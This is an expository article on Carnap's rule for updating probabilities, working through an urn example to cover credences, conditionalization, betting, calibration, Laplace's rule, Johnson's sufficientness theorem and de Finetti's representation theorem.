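# Carnap's rule for updating probabilities, its decision-theoretic justification, and the correction of probability judgments

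## Probability judgments, choices and evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for revising a probability in the light of observations. Carnap's rule averages the probability that a person gave to an event before the observations and the frequency with which the event has occurred so far. For example, suppose an urn holds blue, green and red balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and shakes the urn before drawing again. In six draws, blue came up four times, green once and red once. The problem is to judge how probable it is that the seventh ball will be blue.

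Ann puts the probability of blue at 0.67, the observed frequency, because four of the six balls drawn were blue. Ben puts it at 0.56. Before the first draw he had no reason to expect one colour more than another, so he started from 1/3 for each, and six draws seem to him too few to make that starting point irrelevant. He gives it the weight of three observations, as if he had already seen one ball of each colour, and gets (4 + 1)/(6 + 3) = 5/9. Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, also interprets the weight of the prior as the size of a hypothetical sample. Both answers are defensible, because people who agree on what was drawn can reasonably disagree about how much six draws should count against their prior beliefs.

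### Credences and the laws they obey

The numbers 0.67 and 0.56 are Ann's and Ben's credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes credences from proportions, such as the share of the urn's balls that are blue, by considering what a disagreement about each would involve. If Ann believed that two thirds of the balls were blue and Ben believed that half were, at least one of them would be wrong about the urn. If Ann is merely more confident of blue than Ben is, neither has yet made a mistake. If the owner then tips out the urn and they learn that half the balls are blue, both should change their credences to match that share, 0.5, provided they know nothing else about the next draw.

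Probability has three laws. Every credence lies between 0 and 1. A proposition that must be true has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Ben's credences for the seventh ball are 5/9 for blue, 2/9 for green and 2/9 for red. They must add up to 1 because the ball has to be one of these three colours. His credence that the ball will not be blue is 4/9, whether he adds his credences for green and red or subtracts his credence for blue from 1.

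These figures do not determine how Ben would react to another ball. That depends on his credences about pairs of draws, which the following table gives in ninetieths.

| | Eighth blue | Eighth green | Eighth red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh blue | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Seventh green | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Seventh red | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 20 | 90 |

A conditional probability, or conditional credence, is the credence a person has in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. It equals the credence that both are true divided by the credence in the proposition supposed, which must be above zero. Ben's credence that the seventh and eighth balls will both be blue is 30/90, and his credence that the seventh will be blue is 50/90. So his credence that the eighth will be blue, supposing the seventh is, is 30/50, or 0.6. Without the supposition it is 50/90,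 about 0.56.

The gap between 0.56 and 0.6 reflects Ben's readiness to learn from the draws. If the two numbers were equal, the draws would be probabilistically independent for him, and the colour of the seventh ball would not change his probability for the eighth. The draws are causally independent, since each ball goes back into the urn, but they are not independent in Ben's beliefs. He does not know what the urn contains, so a blue ball is slight evidence that it contains a lot of blue. Someone who had counted the balls of each colour would keep the same probability throughout.

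### Taking in a new observation

Now the seventh ball comes out, and it is blue. Under the rule of conditionalization, a person who learns some evidence E and nothing more should replace each credence with their earlier credence conditional on E. Ben's new credence that the eighth ball will be blue is therefore 0.6.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps that one can follow in the table. First, every possibility that conflicts with the evidence gets probability zero, so the entries in the rows for green and red on the seventh draw become zero. The remaining entries, 30/90, 10/90 and 10/90, add up to only 50/90, so Ben then multiplies each of them by 90/50. They become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1. The rescaling preserves their ratios, so two blues in a row are still three times as probable for Ben as blue followed by green. That seems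 right, since a blue seventh ball fits all three remaining possibilities equally well and gives no reason to favour any of them.

The words "and nothing more" matter because Ben must conditionalize on everything he learned. Suppose he also noticed that the person drawing had looked into the urn and picked out a blue ball on purpose. The ball would then be poor evidence about the mixture, and the rule would no longer prescribe 0.6. In this simple form, the rule also assumes that he is certain of the evidence. If he had only glimpsed a bluish ball in bad light, the case would need a more general treatment.

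### A bet on blue

Credences guide a person's choices only in combination with what that person wants. Suppose that before the seventh draw someone offers Ben a bet for 50p that pays £1 if the ball is blue and nothing otherwise. He has two acts available, buying and declining. If he buys, the state of the world, here the colour of the ball, determines whether he ends up 50p richer or 50p poorer.

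Utility is a number for how strongly a person desires an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the person's credences as weights. If act A leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in S₂ and so on, and Cr stands for credence and U for utility, then

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ).

Decision theorists usually hold that a rational person chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Suppose for now that Ben's utilities equal the pounds he gains or loses. Buying then has an expected utility of 5/9 × 0.50 + 4/9 × (−0.50), or roughly 0.06, and declining has 0, so he should buy. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the word "expected" is a little misleading for such averages, since Ben will win or lose 50p and cannot win 6p.

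At any other price p, the same calculation gives 5/9 − p, so Ben gains on average by buying below about £0.56 and by selling above it. For Ann, the threshold is £0.67. Conversely, one could define a person's credence in a proposition as the highest price at which that person would buy a £1 bet on it. An observer could then measure Ben's credence from his behaviour.

We can infer a person's credence c from the highest price p they would pay for a bet that returns £1 if won only if money has constant marginal utility, meaning each further pound is worth as much to them as the one before. At price p, the person is indifferent between buying and declining the bet, so c times the utility gained by winning 1 − p equals (1 − c) times the utility lost by losing p. With constant marginal utility, this becomes c(1 − p) = (1 − c)p, so p equals c. If each further pound is worth less than the one before,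 the money won is worth less per pound than the money lost, so p must be below c for the two sides to be equal.

The effect can be large. Suppose Ben owns £1, and his utility is the natural logarithm of his wealth, a standard model in which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. If he buys the bet at 50p, he will have £1.50 or 50p, with utilities of about 0.41 and −0.69, against 0 for keeping his pound. With his credence in blue still at 5/9, the expected utility of buying is about −0.08, so he declines a bet that he would accept if his utility were linear in money. The most he would pay is about 43p. For the opposite bet, which pays £1 if the ball is *not* blue, he would pay at most about 33p. An observer who took these prices for credences would conclude that Ben's credences in blue and not-blue add up to about three quarters, although the table shows nothing wrong with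 his beliefs.

Wakker makes the point with larger sums. Someone is indifferent between $300,000 for certain and a bet that pays a million if some event happens. If we divide the price by the prize to get the person's credence, it is 0.3. It is just as plausible that the credence is 0.5 and $300,000 is worth half as much to this person as a million. The same person might then also value a bet *against* the event at $300,000, and the same calculation would give credences of 0.3 that the event happens and 0.3 that it doesn't, which don't add up to 1.

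Small stakes reduce the distortion, because a rich person's utility is almost linear in money over a few pence. But people may not think hard about such small bets, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Alternatively, both price and prize can be stated in units of utility. A credence of 0.56 then corresponds to a fair price of 0.56 units for a bet that pays one unit, whatever the person's attitude to money. This removes the distortion caused by the curvature of utility, but it requires measuring utility first. It also does not help when the bet itself affects the belief. For example, a person who bets a lot on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of the bet.

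### Fitting together, learning, and fitting the facts

An observer who knew Ben's true credences could still ask whether they fit with one another, whether Ben has updated them properly in response to the draws, and whether they fit the urn's actual contents. A person can do well on one of these counts and badly on another.

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose Cara adopts Ann's credence of 0.67 for blue and Ben's credences of 0.22 each for green and red. Each number is reasonable on its own, but they add up to 1.11, and the probabilities of the three colours must add up to 1, so her credences are incoherent. If money has constant marginal utility for her and she buys a bet on each colour that pays £1 if it wins, at prices set by her credences, she will pay £1.11 and collect £1 whichever ball is drawn. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way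 is called a Dutch book.

It is harder to say whether credences change properly with evidence. Conditionalization derives new credences from old ones, so the result depends on the old ones. Suppose that before any draw, Dora gave the same credence to each of the 2,187 possible colour sequences of seven draws. Six draws rule out all but three of these: the observed sequence followed by blue, by green or by red. Conditionalization leaves the three equally probable, so Dora's credence in blue on the seventh draw is 1/3, as it was at the start. Her credences are coherent and she has followed the rule exactly, but even a hundred blue balls in a row would not have changed her credence in blue on the next draw.

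*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does the same calculation for a castaway who sees green birds on an island. It also considers a stranger case, in which the castaway had always been convinced that a hundred green birds would be followed by a pink one. Conditionalizing on a hundred green birds would then make the castaway confident that the next bird will be pink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a hundred black ravens to make the general point that coherence and conditionalization together do not determine whether the credence that the next raven is black should go up or down, so something must also be said about the credences a person starts with.

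The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares coherence with the consistency of ordinary beliefs. Consistent beliefs can all be false, and coherent credences can likewise be far from the facts. A long run of forecasts can reveal this, but a single draw seldom does, since blue can turn up whether a person gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.1.

Calibration is long-run agreement between probability judgments and the facts. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, explains it through weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which they put the probability of rain at about 30 per cent, and the same match holds for the other probabilities they use. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. As Dawid notes, a forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated but of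 no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

Dora's credences can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose two thirds of the balls in the urn are blue, and Dora announces her credences for the next ball before each of 3,000 draws. If she spread her initial credence evenly over all possible sequences of draws, she announces 1/3 for each colour every time. Her credences always add up to 1, and she conditionalizes on every ball. But about 2,000 of the 3,000 balls are blue, so an event to which she always gives probability 1/3 happens about two thirds of the time. The same announcements would have been well calibrated if the urn had held the three colours in equal numbers.

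## Carnap's rule: averaging the prior and the observed frequency

Ann, Ben and Dora all apply the same formula to the urn, with different values of one number. If n_i of the first n observations were of kind i, Carnap's rule gives the probability that the next one will be of kind i as

(n_i + λγ_i)/(n + λ).

Here γ_i (gamma) is the prior probability of kind i, which a person assigns before any observation, and λ (lambda) is the weight of that prior, measured as a number of observations. When a person treats all k kinds alike, γ_i is 1/k. For blue, n_i is 4, n is 6 and γ_i is 1/3. Ann sets λ to 0 and Ben sets it to 3. As λ grows without limit, the formula approaches the credences of Dora, who never learns.

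### Building the formula

Carnap published the rule in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), for the case where all kinds have the same prior. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, reconstructs his reasoning with an urn and a sample just like Ben's. Two numbers are natural candidates for the probability that the next ball is blue. One is the observed frequency, n_i/n = 4/6, which Carnap called the empirical factor. The other is 1/k = 1/3, which depends only on how many kinds a person distinguishes, and which he called the logical factor. Any number between these two is a weighted average of them:

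probability = (W₁ × n_i/n + W₂ × 1/k)/(W₁ + W₂).

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so Carnap could choose one of them freely. He set W₁ to the sample size n and remarked that this needed no theoretical justification, because the choice was not an assertion and only kept the formula simple. He called the other weight λ. Since n × n_i/n is n_i, the average becomes (n_i + λ/k)/(n + λ).

By itself, the formula restricts very little, because every probability p strictly between the two factors corresponds to some positive λ, namely (n_i − np)/(p − 1/k). The restriction comes from requiring λ to stay the same as the sample changes. If Ben still gave blue a probability of 5/9 after sixty draws, forty of them blue, his λ would have risen from 3 to 30, which breaks the rule. With λ at 3, the rule gives 41/63, or about 0.65.

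The table shows what different values of λ imply for the original six draws.

| λ | Share of the weight on the observed frequency, n/(n + λ) | Blue | Green, and likewise red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.619 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.222 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| without limit | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At λ = 6, the prior has the same weight as the six draws. The choice of λ matters less in larger samples. With forty blue balls in sixty draws, λ = 0 still gives 0.667, but λ = 6 now gives 0.636.

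### The straight rule and Laplace's rule

The case λ = 0 is called the straight rule, a name that comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In his 1945 article *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap objected that the rule gives implausible results in small samples. If all three individuals observed so far have some property, the rule makes it certain that the next one will have it too. In the urn example, Ann would be certain after one blue ball that the next would be blue, and would pay a full pound for a bet that returns a pound if it is. The rule is undefined before the first draw, because it divides zero by zero.

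The rule of succession, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids such premature certainty. It sets the probability at (n_i + 1)/(n + 2), which is Carnap's rule with two kinds, equal priors and λ = 2. Carnap objected that Laplace applied it to any property. If we apply it separately to each colour in the urn, we get 5/8 for blue, 2/8 for green and 2/8 for red, a total of 9/8. Even before any draw, the rule gives each of the three exclusive colours a probability of one half. Carnap's rule avoids this problem because the priors must add up to 1. For a property that covers several kinds, such as "not blue", the prior is the sum of those kinds' priors.

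The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* describes a different objection, from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The derivation of Laplace's rule treats the event's probability as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, yet the rule gives a definite 1/2 before any observation. This objection seems less serious. Someone can have credence 1/2 in blue because they think every possible share of blue balls is equally likely, since the average of those shares is 1/2.

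### Carnap's own function, c*

Carnap first favoured Ben's choice, λ = k, which gives (n_i + 1)/(n + k). He called this function c* and originally reached it without mentioning λ, by dividing probability among the possible results before any observations.

In *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), Carnap explains the method with four balls from an urn, each black or white. In the terminology of his technical works, a state-description gives the colour of every ball, for example black, white, black, black, and a structure-description gives only the number of balls of each colour. With four balls there are 16 state-descriptions and five structure-descriptions. The function c* assigns each structure-description the same probability, 1/5, and divides this equally among the state-descriptions that fit it.

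| Black balls among the four | Number of state-descriptions | Probability of the structure-description | Probability of each state-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12/60 | 12/60 |
| 3 | 4 | 12/60 | 3/60 |
| 2 | 6 | 12/60 | 2/60 |
| 1 | 4 | 12/60 | 3/60 |
| 0 | 1 | 12/60 | 12/60 |

Suppose the first three balls are black, white and black. Only two state-descriptions remain. If the fourth ball is black, the sequence contains three black balls and has probability 3/60. If it is white, the sequence contains two of each and has probability 2/60. The probability of black on the fourth draw is therefore 3/5. If the first three balls are all black, the two remaining sequences have probabilities 12/60 and 3/60, so the probability of black is 4/5. The short formula gives the same results, (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5 and (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5.

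A person who uses c* learns because the sequences in the last column differ in probability. The 1/5 for each mixed result is divided among the several orders in which it can occur, whereas four black balls can occur in only one order, which has the whole 1/5. So c* gives uniform sequences a higher probability from the start. If we instead give all 16 state-descriptions the same probability, we get Dora's method, and black on the fourth draw has probability 1/2 whatever the earlier draws were. Carnap rejected the method for that reason, but he noted that distinguished philosophers, including Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein, had proposed it.

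The same calculation works for Ben's urn. Six draws in three colours allow 28 structure-descriptions. The one with four blue, one green and one red covers 30 orders, so Ben's sequence had a prior probability of 1/28 × 1/30 = 1/840. Seven draws allow 36 structure-descriptions, and the one with five blue, one green and one red covers 42 orders, so Ben's sequence followed by another blue had a prior probability of 1/36 × 1/42 = 1/1512. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 840/1512, or 5/9.

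Carnap admitted in 1945 that one could not justify giving structure-descriptions equal probabilities simply by appealing to a lack of reasons for favouring any of them, since they differ conspicuously in their logical features. He thought that only the consequences of c* could justify it. One awkward consequence is that the results depend on how finely a person divides the kinds. If Ben starts to distinguish light red from dark red, k goes up to 4 and his probability for blue falls from 5/9 to 5/10, although he has learned nothing about blue. Carnap's remedy was to fix one division for a whole investigation, made up of all the properties that the investigator wishes to distinguish. His later version, with separate priors γ_i, handles the case better because one can split a kind without changing λ or the priors of the other kinds, as Maher (2010) points out in *Explication of Inductive Probability*.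 Light and dark red then share the 1/3 that red had before, and blue stays at 5/9.

### Updating one observation at a time

Ben need not go back to the whole sample after each draw. Let "old" be his current probability for a kind, and let "outcome" be 1 if the next ball is of that kind and 0 if it isn't. Then

new = old + (outcome − old)/(n + λ + 1),

where n is the number of observations before the new one. This is only a rearrangement of Carnap's rule. Old × (n + λ) equals n_i + λγ_i, so adding the outcome and dividing by n + λ + 1 gives the new probability.

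If the seventh ball is blue, Ben's probability for blue rises by a tenth of the gap between 5/9 and 1, to 0.6, the figure he reached earlier by conditionalizing. If the ball is green, his probability falls to 0.5 for blue, rises from 2/9 to 0.3 for green, and falls to 0.2 for red. The steps get smaller as the sample grows. After 96 draws, one more ball would close only a hundredth of the gap.

Someone who uses the rule has to store only λ, the priors and the three counts. The 2,187 possible colour sequences of seven draws yield only 36 sets of counts, and sequences with the same counts lead to the same probabilities. Anyone who suspected a pattern in the order of the draws would have to store more.

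Ben can also treat the current probabilities as new priors, as long as their weight grows with the sample. After six draws, his prior of 1/3 for blue with weight 3 has become a prior of 5/9 with weight 9. A seventh blue ball then gives (1 + 9 × 5/9)/(1 + 9), again 0.6. If he put 5/9 into the original formula as the prior and counted the same six draws again, his probability would wrongly rise to 0.63 without any new evidence.

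### From one function to a choice of tools

Carnap developed c* at length in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he offered it as an improvement on earlier methods and did not claim that it was the only adequate one. Two years later, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, he made it one of infinitely many methods, one for each value of λ. French connects this change with the observation that scientists and statisticians were using incompatible methods of inference and could not convince one another that their methods were invalid. Carnap thought that these disagreements went much deeper than any in deductive logic.

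He therefore treated the choice of λ as a practical decision, which can be more or less suitable for a purpose but cannot be true or false. He wrote that a person may change an inductive method "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". Someone dissatisfied with a method after using it for a while will look for another, judging methods by how their predictions turned out, how simple their calculations are and perhaps how elegant their rules are. If the current method seems to give observations too little weight, the person can choose a smaller λ.

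The analogy is less helpful with performance. People trust a saw that has cut well because they expect it to go on cutting well, which is itself an inference from past to future. Inferring a method's future errors from its past ones already requires an inductive method. French explains that Carnap saw this and so compared methods in imagined worlds whose contents he stipulated. By 1963 Carnap had also changed his mind about what kind of reason should decide the choice of method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he still allowed people to choose a method in light of particular experiences, but now ranked this below a more principled choice that follows from a prior choice of theoretical framework.

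Carnap worked on the subject until his death in 1970. His last version, the "Basic System", was published in two parts, in 1971 and 1980, and allows unequal priors. Carnap suggested setting γ_i to the proportion of the space of possible attributes that a kind takes up. In Maher's illustration, if red occupies a twentieth of the space of colours, its prior is 1/20. Carnap also tested values of λ on examples and concluded that it should not be much below 1 or much above 2. For Ben's sample, values from 1 to 2 would give blue a probability between 0.583 and 0.619.

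Maher argues that λ should be exactly 2. If a kind has prior 1/2, he finds it natural to treat every value of its unknown physical probability as equally likely, which gives Laplace's rule, where λ = 2. But none of the colours in the urn has prior 1/2, and treating every mixture of three colours as equally likely gives λ = 3, which is Ben's value. The argument therefore sets λ at 2 for Ben only if he has a reason to use the same value whatever the number of kinds.

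### Credence, credibility and total evidence

Carnap's later work brought him closer to those who regard probability as personal degree of belief, such as the statistician Bruno de Finetti. One disagreement seemed to remain, over Carnap's requirement that swapping individuals make no difference to probabilities. Under this requirement, before any evidence is in, "the first ball is blue and the second is red" is as probable as "the first is red and the second is blue". De Finetti thought the requirement reasonable only in special cases, but Carnap replied that they were talking about different things.

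A person's credences at a given time reflect everything that person has learned so far. A credibility function determines which credences would be reasonable on each possible body of evidence. Suppose someone who has looked ahead tells Ben that the ninth ball will be red. This message makes his credences for the eighth and ninth balls differ, which is not irrational. Carnap required equal treatment of the two draws only before the message, when Ben had no reason to treat them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Carnap as agreeing that de Finetti and others were "quite right" to restrict the requirement when they meant credence.

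To get a credence from Carnap's function, a person must apply it to all the relevant evidence available. This is Carnap's requirement of total evidence, which the laws of probability do not imply. If Ben left out two of the blue draws, he would get (2 + 1)/(4 + 3), or about 0.43. That is the correct probability of blue given the other four draws, but Ben should not base his bets on it, because he knows about all six.

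Carnap illustrates the point with three people and a die. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube, and gives the ace a probability of 1/6. The second also knows that it is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which, so the probability is still 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace, and should give it a higher probability. Since the die is the same for all three, the differences in probability must come from what they know.

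The philosopher Alan Hájek has objected that a person's total evidence is not well defined. Someone who watches a coin land heads also learns when it landed, how it bounced, what noise it made, and that they have learned all this. Maher accepts that the concept is vague but not that it is useless, because most of these details are irrelevant to the question at hand and can be left out. That seems right for the urn, where the colours drawn and the way of drawing them cover nearly everything relevant. The concept is harder to apply when people disagree about what is relevant.

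The distinction also helps with a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980, about how evidence can still support a belief once we are certain of the evidence. Ben is now certain that four of the six balls were blue, and something that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything else. But under the probability function he started with, the draws were far from certain, and they raised the probability of blue on the seventh draw from 1/3 to 5/9.

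Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, agrees that evidence alone cannot determine credences and that a person also needs a rule for turning evidence into credences. He objects to Carnap's view that this rule should be permanent. Carnap had conceded that rationality permits many credibility functions, but on Levi's reading he thought that a mature person who had adopted one should keep it for good. Ann could reasonably begin with λ = 0 and Ben with λ = 3, but each would then have to keep that value for life.

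Levi holds that people sometimes have good reasons to revise the rule itself. For example, if Ann and Ben want to investigate the urn together, they might set aside their separate commitments and treat both 0.67 and 0.56 as permissible until they know more. Such a change need not follow conditionalization, which links earlier and later credences only while the rule stays fixed. If Ben moves from λ = 3 to λ = 1 just as he sees the seventh ball come out blue, his credence in blue rises from 5/9 to 2/3, rather than to the 0.6 he would reach by conditionalizing with λ = 3.

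The criticism fits Carnap's late writings better than his 1952 book, in which he expected people to replace their methods as they replace their tools. But freedom to change λ also creates a difficulty, because after these six draws Ben could reach any credence in blue between 1/3 and 2/3 by adjusting λ, without seeing another ball. Levi answers that a revision needs a good reason, though he describes his own proposals about what counts as a good reason as fragments.

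## The assumptions that yield the rule, and where they fail

When Carnap built his rule as a weighted average, he required λ to stay constant as the sample grows. This requirement also follows from assumptions about which features of a sample matter, and a person can judge these assumptions without thinking about λ. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson worked this out in the 1920s, well before Carnap, but his proof appeared only in 1932, after his death. Carnap had read Johnson's statement of one of the assumptions and taken notes on it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he had evidently forgotten this by the late 1940s.

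### Exchangeability and the sufficientness postulate

A person's probabilities are exchangeable if reordering a sequence of observations never changes its probability. In symbols, for any results x₁, …, xₙ and any rearrangement σ of the numbers 1 to n,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n)).

Ben's credences pass this test. He gives blue, blue, green a probability of 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/30, and green, blue, blue a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5, also 1/30. The assumption suits the urn because each ball goes back and the owner shakes the urn before the next draw, so a blue ball on the second draw is as informative as one on the fifth.

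The sufficientness postulate concerns the next observation. It requires that the probability of kind i depend only on how often i has occurred and on the size of the sample:

P(Xₙ₊₁ = i | X₁, …, Xₙ) = f_i(n_i, n).

The postulate would require the same probability for blue if both non-blue balls in Ben's sample had been green, and Carnap's rule gives 5/9 in both cases. The statistician I. J. Good first called the assumption the "sufficiency" postulate, but later changed the name to "sufficientness" to avoid confusion with an established term in statistics.

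Johnson's postulate is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose Ben knows that the owner often fills urns with only two colours. Drawing four blue balls and two green ones then suggests that this urn holds no red, which should raise his probability for blue. His credences could still be exchangeable, but they would violate the postulate. Johnson did not think it held everywhere, and wrote that a logician who proposes such a postulate must carefully indicate the conditions under which it has practical value.

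### Johnson's theorem

Johnson's published proof was a sketch with gaps, which Zabell filled in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (1984). Besides the two assumptions above, the proof requires at least three kinds and a positive probability for every finite sequence of results.

Fix the sample size at six for now. Let B(m) be the probability that the next ball is blue if m of the six were blue, and define G(m) and R(m) in the same way for green and red. The postulate justifies this notation, since it makes the rest of the sample irrelevant. The three probabilities must add up to 1 for every possible sample, so for Ben's sample

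B(4) + G(1) + R(1) = 1.

If the red ball had been blue instead, the equation would have been

B(5) + G(1) + R(0) = 1.

Subtracting one from the other gives B(5) − B(4) = R(1) − R(0). The same comparison works for any m from zero to five. If there are m blue balls, one red and the rest green, turning the red ball blue shows that B(m + 1) − B(m) = R(1) − R(0). So every additional blue ball raises the probability of blue by the same amount b, and B(m) has the linear form a_B + bm. Exchanging the roles of the colours shows that b is the same for all three.

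Adding the three linear formulas for any sample of six gives a_B + a_G + a_R + 6b = 1. If b is positive, let λ = (a_B + a_G + a_R)/b and γ_B = a_B/(a_B + a_G + a_R). Then B(m) = (m + λγ_B)/(6 + λ), which is Carnap's rule for samples of six.

The assumptions so far allow a person to use one λ after six draws and another after seven. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026), a paper in learning theory, notes a similar limit: a condition of this type at a single sample size does not determine a person's prior. Exchangeability rules out such a change in λ. Suppose Ben used λ = 3 after six draws but λ = 30 after seven. His probability for blue and then green would be 5/9 × 11/37, about 0.17, and for green and then blue it would be 2/9 × 14/37, about 0.08. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal, because only the order of the two draws differs.

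In general, write λ′ and γ′ for the values after one more draw. If blue-then-green and green-then-blue are equally probable, the denominators cancel and leave

(n_B + λγ_B)(n_G + λ′γ′_G) = (n_G + λγ_G)(n_B + λ′γ′_B).

Applying this to an all-green sample and an all-blue one, then subtracting, gives λγ_B + λγ_G = λ′γ′_B + λ′γ′_G. The same holds for blue with red and for green with red, and the three sums determine the individual terms. So each λγ_i stays the same when the sample grows by one, and so does their total, λ. Once a person has settled the priors, λ is the only constant left to choose.

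The argument assumed that b was positive. If b is zero, the draws are independent in the person's beliefs, as they are for Dora. A negative b is possible only when the observations must end. For example, if a person draws without replacement from an urn that holds five blue, three green and two red balls, the probability that the next ball is blue is (5 − n_B)/(10 − n), which is Carnap's formula with λ = −10. Ann's straight rule falls outside the theorem because, after one blue ball, it gives every sequence that continues with green a probability of zero.

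With only two kinds, the proof fails at the first step. Without green balls, the only way to add a blue ball to a sample of fixed size is to replace a red one, so the equations merely repeat that the two probabilities add up to 1. The sufficientness postulate is then empty, because the number of blue balls and the sample size already determine everything about the sample except the order. Suppose an urn is either three quarters blue or one quarter blue, with equal credence in each. After three draws with no, one, two or three blue balls, the probability that the next ball is blue is 0.27, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.73. These probabilities depend only on the number of blue balls and the sample size, but they don't rise in equal steps, so they satisfy the postulate and violate Carnap's rule. Deriving the rule for two kinds requires assuming outright that the probability is linear in the number of blue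 balls, as Carnap did in 1959.

Wakker states assumptions of this sort as conditions on a person's choices between bets, but the algebra above needs no choices, only probabilities.

### De Finetti's theorem and the Dirichlet prior

Exchangeability alone already has a surprising consequence. De Finetti's representation theorem applies to any exchangeable sequence that could continue without end. For two kinds, blue and not blue, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that every particular sequence with m blue balls in n draws has the probability

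∫ θᵐ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dμ(θ).

Someone who believed that the urn had a fixed but unknown share θ of blue balls, with credence distributed over the values of θ according to μ, would calculate this way. So a person who merely regards the order of the draws as irrelevant has the same probabilities as a person who believes in an unknown fixed share. The theorem has the same form for three colours, with a distribution over possible mixtures.

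The theorem can fail for short sequences. If both balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with one red and one black, the two orders are equally probable, but no distribution over θ gives two reds a probability of zero while allowing one red. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) cites a finite version by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that bounds the error. If six draws in three colours could be extended to an exchangeable sequence of 10,000, some mixture matches the probability of every event in those six draws to within 0.0036.

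De Finetti's theorem doesn't specify μ, but Johnson's assumptions imply that it is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of θ_i^(λγ_i − 1) over all kinds i. For Ben, every λγ_i is 1, so the exponents are zero and every mixture of the three colours is equally likely.

A short calculation confirms that conditionalizing from this prior gives Carnap's rule. Merge green and red into "not blue". Ben's prior density for the share of blue is then proportional to 1 − θ, since his λγ is 1 for blue and 2 for not blue. Four blue balls and two others multiply it by θ⁴(1 − θ)², so the new density is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)³. The probability that the next ball is blue is the average of θ under this density:

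∫ θ⁵(1 − θ)³ dθ ÷ ∫ θ⁴(1 − θ)³ dθ = (5! × 3!/9!) ÷ (4! × 3!/8!) = 5/9.

For any λ and γ_i, the same steps give (n_i + λγ_i)/(n + λ). So Carnap's rule is a special case of conditionalization, with λ and the γ_i describing the prior. Conditionalizing from a prior of a different shape gives a different rule, and most of the repairs discussed below change the prior's shape.

Carnap and de Finetti disagreed about exchangeability, the requirement that swapping individuals make no difference to the probabilities. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that for de Finetti it is a personal judgment that presupposes some knowledge of the situation. Someone who uses the rule while denying its assumptions is inconsistent, but nobody has to accept the assumptions. De Finetti's view fits the urn example better. Ben ignores the order of the draws because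 he saw the owner shake the urn. If he knew nothing about how the balls were drawn, it is hard to see why he would be rationally required to ignore their order.

### Laws without exceptions

Suppose all six balls had been blue. Under Carnap's rule with λ = 3, the next is blue with probability 7/9, and the next hundred are all blue with probability 0.005. The probability that all future draws are blue falls towards zero as their number grows. The law that every ball drawn will be blue therefore has probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan noticed the same consequence of Laplace's rule. If 100 of 1,100 instances have been examined and all agree, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the other 1,000 all agreeing too. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys remarked that this "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody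 else's".

The sufficientness postulate is the assumption at fault, as Zabell (1996) argues in *Confirming universal generalizations*. It makes the probability that the next ball is green depend only on the number of draws and how many were green. After six draws without a green ball, that probability is therefore 1/9, whether all six balls were blue or five were blue and one was red. But the red ball would rule out the hypothesis that the urn is all blue, which is still possible after six blue balls.

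Carnap replied that we don't need to confirm the law itself and can instead ask how probable it is that the next instance will conform to it. That probability is enough for a bet on the seventh ball, but it is less satisfying for an inspector who must decide whether an entire shipment is sound.

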